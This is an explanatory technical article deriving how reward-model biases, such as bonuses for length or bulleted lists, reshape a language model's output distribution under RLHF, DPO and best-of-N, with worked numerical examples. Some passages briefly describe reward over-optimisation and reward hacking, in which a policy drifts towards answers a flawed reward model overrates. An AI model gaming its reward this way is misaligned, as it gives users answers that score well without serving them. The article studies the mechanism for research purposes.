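# How reward-model bias reshapes a language model's output distribution after RLHF: mechanism and evidence

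## What are a reward model, RLHF and an output distribution?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Further training then changes the language model's probability distribution over answers, making high-scoring answers more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems whose goals are hard to specify exactly, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The reward model only approximates what people want, and where it favours something for no good reason, training can carry that preference into the language model's answers.

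### Token and answer probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

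Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the answer is "The capital is Canberra". If the four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, each given the text before it, and the marker that ends the answer has a probability of 0.9, we multiply the five numbers to get the probability of the whole answer, about 0.23. Longer answers have tiny probabilities. With a geometric average of 0.8 per token, a particular 300-token answer turns up about once in 10^29 draws, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

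The output distribution is the full list of possible answers to a prompt with their probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model in training a policy when they treat it as such a distribution. The list is too long to write out, but its broad features are easy to estimate. For instance, the probability that an answer contains bold text is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that contain it, and you can estimate this fairly well from a few hundred samples.

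Temperature, T, is a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities without any training. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the candidate tokens are Canberra at 0.7, Sydney at 0.2 and Melbourne at 0.1, Canberra rises to 0.91 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.52 at T = 2. Lambert (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics*, an early draft of the textbook, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common settings when developers sample several answers for a reward model to choose from. The adjustment does not use reward scores. Anyone comparing a model before and after RLHF has to hold temperature constant, or a change of setting may look like an effect of training.

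### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. In the web edition of his textbook, the RLHF Book, Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation names George W. Bush, then moves on to an Arizona senator, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later training stages, answers in two sentences.

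Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but changes the data, so that the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used on the order of 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. RLHF then usually starts from the SFT model and keeps a frozen copy of it as the reference model.

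The next step is to collect preference data. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Many developers now give some or all of this work to an AI judge. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent.

To build the reward model, developers commonly take the SFT model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number at the last token of the answer. They train this model to score the preferred answer in each comparison higher than the rejected one. The score applies to the whole answer, even though the policy generates the answer token by token.

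Policy optimisation is the last stage of the classic recipe. The policy generates answers to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring answers more probable. No person has to read these answers. The training signal now comes from what the reward model learned from the comparisons, including its mistakes.

Training recipes have since become more complicated. Tülu 3 follows its preference stage with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. DeepSeek R1's training uses preference reward models near the end, after large-scale reasoning training. For several 2026 models, the final step is to merge specialised models into one. A released model therefore differs from its base model for many reasons. To isolate the effect of the reward, a researcher needs checkpoints from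 just before and just after the stage that used it.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability of winning:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B has 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives an 82% chance that the labeller will choose A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. This loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B, and the correction to the network is larger in the second case.

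The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 82%, so a score of 2.0 alone doesn't show whether an answer is good. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the constant added to their rewards can vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the result. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that such shifts don't change the optimised policy either, since they change the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount.

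The size of the differences in reward also affects the policy. Doubling the gap in the example to 3.0 raises the predicted win rate to 95% and doubles the reward's pull on the policy. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues note. A test that counts only how often the reward model picks the right answer would miss this difference.

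The formula may also fit this task poorly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that it was made for multi-player games and that it is unclear why it should work for answers that enter so few comparisons. A chess player's rating can rest on hundreds of games, but an answer in a preference dataset may appear in only one comparison or a handful, and the answers that the policy later writes appear in none. The reward model has to score those new answers by features they share with answers in its training data, and these features can be length or formatting just as well as correctness.

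### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Developers rarely let the policy chase reward without restraint. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. In words, it is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the log-ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's probability for the same answer:

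KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) × log[policy(y) / reference(y)]

The sum runs over all answers y to a prompt, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. As a simple example, we can group answers by whether they contain bold text. If training raises the share with bold text from the reference model's 50% to 90%, the divergence between the two sets of shares is 0.37. If the reference model's share was 1% instead, the divergence is 3.8, about ten times as much. The penalty is heaviest where the policy puts a lot of probability on text that the reference model would hardly ever write.

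The reward model is also least reliable there, because its training comparisons contained few such answers. Lambert lists what over-optimised models tend to produce: repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematics that is easy to follow but badly wrong. The penalty also protects the general abilities that the model had before RLHF. However, it restricts changes that earn deserved rewards as well as those that earn undeserved ones.

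The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, and a smaller β gives the reward more influence. The objective has an exact solution, which is an exponential tilt of the reference model towards high-reward answers. The strength of this tilt is k = 1/β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for this inverse, so a large β in its formulas means a weak penalty. Practical methods differ in how they approximate or bypass the exact solution.

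Early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples answers from the current policy, scores them and updates the policy in limited steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the log-ratio of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. A bias in the pairs can therefore also reach a DPO-trained policy. Best-of-N draws N answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

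### What counts as reward bias

Reward bias is a systematic difference in reward between answers that differ in some feature, such as length, but are equal in the quality the developers want the reward to measure. Suppose a reward model gives 2 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, whatever their length. If long answers are correct 80% of the time and short ones 50%, the long answers average 1.6 and the short ones 1.0. The reward gap, the difference between those two averages on the same prompt, is 0.6, and none of it is bias because equally correct answers get the same reward. If the model also adds 0.3 to every long answer, correct or not, the gap grows to 0.9, of which 0.3 is bias. Someone who saw only the two averages couldn't tell how much of the gap was bias.

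An experiment has to hold quality fixed to do that. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) generated three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477 words. They require only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same, so that padding never causes a wrong answer to beat a right one. This is sensible, since a reader might reasonably prefer 171 words to 477 on a school problem, but would hardly prefer a wrong answer to a long correct one.

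Bias in this sense includes more than social prejudice. A reward model that scores the same advice lower when it appears in a particular dialect has a socially harmful bias, but one that adds a little reward for bullet points is also biased, even though no prejudice is involved. Both biases enter the policy through the same mechanism, although Fein and colleagues place fairness among the biases that depend on context and are likely to resist simple correction.

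If a reward model's scoring errors are random and unrelated to length, they cancel when averaged over many long and many short answers. A bonus of 0.3 for length remains however many answers are averaged. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. The bias in human data can only be relatively low, because Lambert also warns in the same book that human comparisons favour flattery, verbosity, certain formatting habits and answers that open in a certain way. Random error can still do harm, because picking the top scorer out of many answers favours answers that were scored too high by chance, but it doesn't steadily push the policy towards any one feature.

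Whether a feature deserves its reward depends on the context. Length is the standard example, since an extra paragraph may deserve a higher reward when it adds evidence to a summary but not when it repeats a calculation. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the preference for long answers as a spurious correlation and suggests that annotators may unconsciously take length as a sign of quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also aims to remove the effect, but acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for long ones.

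Lamparth and colleagues build this dependence into their formal definition. They call a feature spurious, for a particular collection of prompts and answers, if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are known. Length could be spurious for arithmetic questions but relevant for essay requests. They add that preference data alone can't fully determine which features are spurious. If labellers reliably choose longer answers, a reward model that scores longer answers higher has fitted its data correctly. Whether that is a bias depends on whether its developers wanted to measure the labellers' approval or something the labellers were supposed to judge, such as accuracy.

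## How does a reward change the probability of an answer?

The reward model is finished before policy optimisation starts, so any bias in its scores is already present. For each prompt, the penalised objective has exactly one best policy, which we can derive in a few lines of algebra. The formula for this policy relates the change in an answer's probability to its reward, so we can use it to calculate how much more often a feature such as a bulleted list will appear.

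### Deriving the tilt

For a single prompt, the objective in full is

Σ policy(y) × r(y) − β × Σ policy(y) × log[policy(y) / reference(y)]

where both sums run over all possible answers y. Since r(y) is the same as β × log exp(r(y)/β), where exp(x) is e to the power x, we can move the reward inside the logarithm and merge the two sums:

−β × Σ policy(y) × log[policy(y) / (reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

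This would be a KL divergence, multiplied by −β, if the terms reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) added up to one. They generally don't, so we call their sum Z and divide by it:

tilted(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β × log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ tilted). The policy does not affect the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted distribution is the unique best policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof of the same result. Shapira and colleagues trace the formula to papers from 2006 and 2010.

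The exponential comes from the logarithm in the penalty. At the optimum, r(y) − β × log-ratio(y) has the same value for every answer, because otherwise shifting a little probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the objective. An answer with a higher reward therefore has a higher log-ratio, and equal increases in reward multiply the probability by equal factors.

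Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z:

log[tilted(A) / tilted(B)] = log[reference(A) / reference(B)] + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

The log-odds between two answers shift by their reward difference divided by β, regardless of the other answers to the prompt. The final odds also depend on the starting odds. Suppose A's reward is 1.0 higher than B's, but the reference model writes B ten times as often as A. At β = 0.5, the odds of A against B rise from 0.1 to 0.74, so the optimal policy still writes B more often. A becomes more likely than B only when β is below about 0.43. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that if the worse answer is sufficiently more likely under the reference model, it is also more likely at the optimum of RLHF.

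### A worked example

Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers to a prompt contain a bulleted list, and the reward model adds 0.5 to the reward of any answer with one. Apart from this bonus, answers with and without lists have the same distribution of rewards. The odds of a list start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the tilt multiplies them by exp(0.5/β). The table also includes two other starting points.

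| β | k = 1/β | Odds of a list multiplied by | Share if it starts at 1% | Share if it starts at 20% | Share if it starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 3% | 40% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 7.4 | 7% | 65% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 148 | 60% | 97% | 99.9% |

These values of β are realistic. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports a set of experiments that used values between 0.05 and 5. Over that range, the share of lists would fall from more than 99.9% to 22% as β increases, so the same bias can be overwhelming or barely visible depending on β.

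A modest reward bonus of 0.5 for lists means, under the Bradley-Terry model, that labellers choose the answer with a list 62% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal, or odds of about 1.65 to 1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing a list by 1.65 raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model writes lists half the time and β = 1, the optimal policy writes them 62% of the time, matching the labellers' rate. A smaller β makes the policy favour lists more strongly than the labellers did. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.65 to the tenth power, or about 148.

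The bonus doesn't change the proportions within each group, so two answers that both contain lists and earn the same reward keep the same relative probability. However, features that often occur with lists also become more common. Suppose 60% of the reference answers with lists also have headings, compared with 10% of those without lists, so that 20% of all answers have headings. At β = 0.25, the share with headings rises to 42%, even though the reward model doesn't reward headings. A change in how often a feature appears after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward model favours the feature itself.

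### Reading a reward off a policy

The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × log[tilted(y) / reference(y)] + β × log Z

so β times the log-ratio equals the reward, up to a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. In the example at β = 0.25, lists go from 20% to 65%, a log-ratio of 1.18, while answers without lists go from 80% to 35%, a log-ratio of −0.82. The difference is 2.0, and multiplying it by 0.25 gives back the bonus of 0.5. To recover a single answer's reward we would also need Z, which is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive.

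Their method, DPO, avoids the problem, because Z is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. They replace the rewards in the reward model's training loss with log-ratios, and obtain a loss that applies to the policy directly:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log-ratio(chosen) − log-ratio(rejected)])

The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the policy's implied reward puts in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that the log-ratios of some policy can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, apart from the constant for each prompt.

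A bias in the preference pairs changes the policy as much under DPO as it does under the tilt. If labellers choose the list in 62% of pairs where the answers are otherwise equal, and DPO fits those choices exactly, the policy ends up with the shares in the table.

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair. If the reference model favours the rejected answer too strongly, DPO can reduce its loss while the policy continues to favour that answer. This matters to a developer who wants the final model to give the better answer the higher probability. But the algebra above doesn't depend on their condition. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough of them for each pair, the DPO loss is lowest at the tilted distribution, whichever answer the reference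 model favours. Where the RLHF policy still favours the rejected answer, Yang and colleagues themselves describe it as the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty.

The equivalence is weaker for real preference data, which usually has one label per pair. If the same answer wins every time a pair appears, DPO's loss keeps falling however large the gap between the log-ratios becomes. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO's implied rewards drifted towards infinite size in this way.

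### How often a feature appears

The list example assumed a uniform bonus. Real reward models give a range of scores to answers with lists and a different range to answers without them. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for this general case. Let g(y) be 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let k = 1/β. Then

change in the feature's frequency = Cov[g, exp(k × r)] / mean of exp(k × r)

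where the covariance and the mean are both taken over answers from the reference model. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. The proof takes two steps. The feature's frequency under the tilted policy is the reference model's mean of g × exp(k × r), divided by the mean of exp(k × r). Subtracting the original frequency leaves the covariance on top. The result also holds if g is a graded measure, such as the number of words in an answer, as long as it is bounded.

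For a feature that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / mean of exp(k × r)

Here p is the feature's frequency in the reference model, M₁ is the mean of exp(k × r) among answers with the feature, and M₀ is the same mean among answers without it. The feature becomes more common if M₁ > M₀ and less common if M₁ < M₀.

The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when the reference model is evenly split and 0.01 when the feature appears in 1% of answers. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly disappears when the reference model is confident, which is true for moderate tilts but not for strong ones, because the exponential eventually outgrows the small starting share. In the table's first column of shares, a feature that starts at 1% reaches only 7% at β = 0.25 but 60% at β = 0.1.

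When k is small, exp(k × r) is close to 1 + k × r, and the formula simplifies:

change ≈ k × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

With the list example's numbers and k = 0.5, the approximation gives an increase from 20% to 24%, which is nearly exact. At k = 4 it gives 52%, while the true value is 65%, and above k = 10 it gives more than 100%. Because the approximation is accurate for small k, a positive reward gap guarantees that the feature becomes more common under a sufficiently weak tilt. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this for averages over many prompts, but their theorem gives no threshold for how weak the tilt has to be.

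A stronger tilt can reverse the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with rare high-reward answers. To illustrate with numbers, suppose every answer with a list earns a reward of 1, while 1% of answers without lists earn 3 and the rest earn 0. The average reward is then 0.97 higher for answers with lists. Lists start at 20% of answers and rise to 36% at k = 1, but fall to 27% at k = 2 and 6% at k = 3, because the rare answers with a reward of 3 make up a growing share. Someone who measured only the average gap would predict an increase at every value of k.

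Rare answers are hard to find by sampling from the reference model. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a case in which the reference model gives bad answers with a small total probability ε, and the reward model scores them higher than good ones by a margin γ. The bad answers make up at least half of the policy's output once

k ≥ log[(1 − ε) / ε] / γ

If ε is one in a thousand and the margin is 1, this happens at k = 6.9, or a β of about 0.14. If ε is one in a million, it happens at k = 13.8, so making the bad answers a thousand times rarer only doubles the k required. A developer who checked the reward model on a thousand ordinary samples would expect to see about one bad answer in the first case and would very probably see none in the second.

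### Following the tilt as it strengthens

Shapira and colleagues also calculate how fast a feature's frequency changes as k increases. The rate at any point is the covariance between the feature and the reward, taken over answers from the policy at that point:

d(frequency) / dk = Cov[g, r] under the current policy

For a feature that is either present or absent, the share of answers with it, p, changes with k at a rate of p × (1 − p) times the current reward gap. In the list example, the gap stays at 0.5, so the share follows an S-shaped curve. It rises by 8 percentage points per unit of k at the start and by 12.5 points when half of all answers contain lists. At k = 10, the rate falls to about 1.3 points because few answers without lists remain.

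In the example with rare high-reward answers, the gap changes as k increases. The tilt raises the share of 3s among the answers without lists, which raises their average reward. At k = 1.3 that average reaches 1, the gap closes, and the share of lists peaks at 38%. Beyond this point, answers without lists have the higher average reward. A gap measured on the reference model's answers can therefore become outdated during training, so developers who want to know whether a feature will become more or less common should measure the gap again on samples from later checkpoints.

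The same rule applied to the reward gives the reward's variance, which can't be negative, so a stronger tilt never lowers the average learned reward, even when it makes the answers worse by other measures.

### Selecting the best of N

Best-of-N changes the output distribution without training. Shapira and colleagues show that its effect on a feature has a similar form:

change in the feature's frequency = N × Cov[g, U^(N − 1)]

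U is the answer's reward quantile, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. An answer is selected if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability U^(N − 1). Any of the N draws could be the one selected. The formula is exact if there are no ties.

Best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank, so doubling every reward leaves its result unchanged, whereas it doubles the strength of a tilt. The effect of a list bonus therefore depends on its size relative to the other differences in reward. With N = 2 and a bonus so large that every list outranks every answer without one, the share of lists rises from 20% to 36%. If the bonus is 0.5 and the remaining variation in reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the share rises only to about 24%. A larger N puts more weight on the top of the ranking, so best-of-N can favour a feature that is common among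 the highest-scoring answers even if answers with that feature have a lower average reward.

Researchers can also approximate the tilt by sampling. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 8,192 reference answers per prompt, each weighted in proportion to exp(k × r). As the number of comparisons used to train the reward model grew, the true reward followed the same curve under this weighting as under best-of-N. The method is convenient for predicting a reward's effect before a training run. But a pool of 8,192 answers will usually miss any answer much rarer than one in ten thousand, and such answers can dominate a strong tilt.

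### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the tilt as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. In the simplest case, the reward is a strict rule, such as a ban on curse words, and the posterior excludes every answer that contains one while keeping the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A graded reward changes the relative probabilities without ruling any answer out. At β = 0.25, the evidence favours an answer with a list over an equally good answer without one by a factor of 7.4.

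On this reading, RLHF training is a form of variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior, here the tilted distribution. This follows from the derivation above, because maximising the objective means minimising the policy's divergence from that distribution. Korbak and colleagues value distinguishing the choice of target from the training meant to reach it, because either can fail separately. Reward bias is part of the target, so a better training algorithm will reproduce the bias more faithfully.

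They also use the reading to defend the KL penalty. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, which they argue would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. When the paper was discussed online, some researchers disagreed, arguing that a model often should settle on the single output that looks best, and that developers who want variety should reward it directly rather than keep the model close to web text. They thought the penalty was mainly useful for keeping the policy exploring and slowing its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. The reply was that people who doubt that feedback on hard questions will ever be reliable have good reason to stay near the prior. Both sides accept the formula but disagree about what developers should aim for. The reply has some merit if the reward is biased, because removing the penalty in the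 list example would put a list in every answer.

Another objection is that some models interact with something during training, such as a search engine or a person, so the text includes material the model didn't write. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the equivalence extends to whole sequences of steps, with the reward attached to the complete sequence. The proof covers the case where the policy can choose any distribution over sequences. But if a search engine returns unpredictable results, the model controls only its own steps and can't make favourable results more likely, so it may be unable to reach the exact tilt.

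Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β and doesn't explain an earlier finding that average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The tilt formula partly explains this finding. If the reference model's rewards are normally distributed with variance v, a tilt of strength k raises the average reward by k × v and produces a divergence of k² × v / 2, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. However, this result applies to the optimal policies at different values of k, and the checkpoints of a single training run need not follow them.

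### How closely real training follows the formula

An answer with a probability of zero under the reference model stays at zero, because the tilt only multiplies the reference probability. In practice, language models give almost every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. But PPO learns only from answers that the policy samples. If an answer has a probability of one in a trillion, a run of a few million samples will almost certainly not include it, however high its reward. The policy may still approach it in stages, by first learning similar answers that are less rare.

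Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may also be unable to represent the tilted distribution. The network produces an answer token by token and uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update for one prompt also affects others.

Experiments confirm that real runs fall short of the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared methods across 22 runs. PPO and DPO have the same objective, yet DPO earned more reward at every level of divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the true reward. If both methods had reached the optimum for that reward, their results would have fallen on the same curve of reward against divergence. This comparison comes from the inventors of DPO, but *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also found that PPO fell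 short. On a helpfulness task, standard PPO beat the reference model 81% of the time, while a variant with two KL penalties beat it 90% of the time. The gap between standard PPO and such variants widened as the policy moved further from the reference model.

Some developers now leave out the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent examples on tasks with rule-based rewards. When β is zero, the formula predicts that the distribution collapses completely onto the top-scoring answers, so the actual output depends on how far training gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats stopping at a chosen KL divergence as an implicit penalty, and notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference by comparison. It also cautions that the Bayesian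 result is an idealised limit that only suggests what happens in practice.

Other developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Under the formula, two full rounds of training at the same β multiply the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) twice, so they have the same effect as one round at half the β. Ackermann and colleagues found that these resets also led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate. The formula doesn't account for this effect because it depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, not on the path training takes.

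## How does a score for a whole answer change single tokens?

The tilt applies to whole answers, but a language model generates one token at a time. To see how a reward affects a particular token, we need that token's probability at a given point in the answer under the tilted distribution.

### The token rule

Take a partial answer, such as the first ten tokens. Its tilted probability is the sum of the tilted probabilities of all the full answers that begin with it. Each full answer contributes its reference probability times exp(k × r), divided by Z, so the sum is

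tilted(partial answer) = reference(partial answer) × W(partial answer) / Z

where W is the average of exp(k × r) over the reference model's completions of that partial answer. The probability of the next token is the probability of the longer partial answer divided by that of the shorter one. Z cancels, which leaves

tilted(token | text so far) = reference(token | text so far) × W(text so far + token) / W(text so far)

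The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one. A token's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times W, the average of exp(k × r) over what the reference model would write after that token. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* and call W the soft value. They also prove that drawing tokens one by one with this rule gives the same distribution over answers as tilting whole answers. The network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Applying the rule is equivalent to adding each token's log W to its logit.

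W is similar to the value function in reinforcement learning, which gives the average reward expected from a given point onwards. Dividing log W by k puts it on the same scale as the reward. For small k the result is close to the average reward, and as k grows it approaches the highest reward any completion can reach. The tilt therefore favours tokens with variable outcomes. Suppose one token leads to rewards of 0 and 2 equally often, while another always leads to a reward of 1. Their average rewards are equal, but at k = 1 their values of W are 4.19 and 2.72, so the first token's odds against the second rise by 54%.

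### An opening word that earns nothing

Suppose every answer to a prompt opens with either "Certainly" or "The". The reward model adds 2 to the score of any answer that contains a list, and no other difference between answers affects the reward. With k = 1, a list multiplies an answer's weight by exp(2), or about 7.39.

| Opening | Share before | List follows, before | W | Share after | List follows, after |
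|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 10% | 50% | 4.19 | 22% | 88% |
| "The" | 90% | 10% | 1.64 | 78% | 45% |

Lists rise from 14% of all answers to 55%. The word "Certainly" gets no reward itself, but it becomes more than twice as common because the reference model tends to write lists after it. "The" becomes less common even though it isn't penalized.

Every answer with a list has the same total log-ratio, 1.36, but how it is divided among the tokens depends on the opening word. If the answer opens with "Certainly", that word accounts for 0.80 and the later choice to write a list for 0.57. If it opens with "The", that word accounts for −0.14 and the choice of a list for 1.51. Once the list has begun, the reward is settled and the remaining tokens keep their reference probabilities. A token's log-ratio therefore measures how much the token changed the reward the answer was likely to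 receive, not how the reward model scores the word itself.

A word can become more common even when the reward model penalizes it. If the reward model subtracted 0.5 from every answer that opens with "Certainly", the word's probability would still rise from 10% to 15%. The penalty would have to reach 0.94 to cancel the advantage the word gets from the lists that follow it.

The original reward also limits how often answers can open with "Certainly". In the reference model, 36% of answers with lists open with this word, and the tilt never changes that proportion because all answers with lists earn the same reward. Even if a very strong tilt put a list in every answer, only 36% of answers would open with "Certainly".

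When a word is over-frequent in a trained model, a researcher can compare its share before and after training, separately for answers with and without lists. If the share is stable within each group, the change in how many answers contain lists is enough to explain the word's rise. This comparison works only if the researcher has guessed the right feature. A more direct test is to replace the word in finished answers and score them again. This can show that the word earns no reward, even if the researcher doesn't know which feature does.

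### How training approaches the rule

Nobody computes W during RLHF, because it is an average over every possible completion. PPO and similar methods instead estimate a token's effect from sampled answers. Each answer has only one score, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to it, which is called credit assignment. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the final token receives the whole score, every earlier token receives zero, and each token also gets a KL penalty. Applying the penalty token by token is consistent with the original objective, because the KL divergence between two distributions over answers equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

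The algorithm then computes an advantage, which measures how much better an outcome was than expected. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), one of the simpler methods, compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt and applies the difference to every token. In the list example, the average reward before training is 0.28. An answer with a list has an advantage of about 1.72, so the update makes all its tokens more likely, including those unrelated to the list. An answer without a list has an advantage of −0.28, so all its tokens become less likely.

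Averaging over many samples removes most of the credit that irrelevant words receive by chance. Half of the answers that open with "Certainly" contain lists, so the word's average advantage is 0.72, while that of "The" is −0.08. A word equally common in answers with and without lists has an average advantage of zero. For a very weak tilt, the token rule gives the same difference of 0.8 between the two openings. In a small batch, however, an irrelevant word may appear mostly in high-scoring answers by chance, and the update will then raise its probability.

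PPO usually reduces this noise with a second network, trained to predict the final reward from a partial answer. If its predictions were perfect, they would start at 0.28, rise to 1.0 after "Certainly" and reach 2.0 when the list began. PPO can then credit each token with roughly how much the prediction rose after it. The predictions have to change as the policy changes. At the ideal policy, all answers score the same once the penalty is subtracted.

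Li and colleagues run the reward model on each partial answer and reward each token with the change in score that it causes. When a model is asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse and replies "Yes" and a short sentence, the standard method assigns the whole score of 0.8 to the end marker, while their method assigns the largest share to "Yes". The token rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every answer, so subtracting it doesn't change the optimal policy. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, their method earned higher rewards than standard PPO and RLOO.

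Those results show that how credit is distributed affects how far a training run gets, even when the best policy is unchanged. Another method, which distributes credit according to the reward model's attention weights, did worse than standard PPO on the question-answering task. Redistributing credit doesn't remove a bias from the reward. A list would still earn 2 points in total, and more precise credit could help the policy learn to write lists sooner.

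### Where training departs from the rule

The ideal tilt preserves the relative probability of two answers with equal rewards. Gradient updates don't preserve it during training, because common answers are sampled and reinforced more often than rare ones. Suppose a model completes a task in style A in 30% of attempts, completes it in style B in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. Both styles earn a reward of 1 and failures earn 0. If the tilt reduces failures to 1%, A makes up 74% of attempts and B 25%, which is still about three to one. If plain gradient updates to the three logits, with no KL penalty, reduce failures to 1%, A makes up 95% and B 4%. With a KL penalty, enough further training would restore the original ratio, but real runs may stop long before that. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the same rich-get-richer effect in simulations, including for differences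 in behaviour that don't affect the reward. So a habit's growth during training doesn't prove that the reward model favours it, directly or indirectly.

The network's shared weights also cause departures from the exact tilt. Suppose that some training prompts ask for poems, that the reference model opens 10% of its answers to them with "Certainly", and that all answers to these prompts receive the same reward. The exact tilt would leave the share at 10%. But an update that raises the probability of "Certainly" on prompts where lists follow it also changes weights that the network uses for poems, so the word may become more common there too. Only the penalty opposes this increase, because every poem receives the same reward. Raising the share from 10% to 22% adds about 0.06 to the penalty at β = 1, which is small compared with the bonus of 2 for a list.

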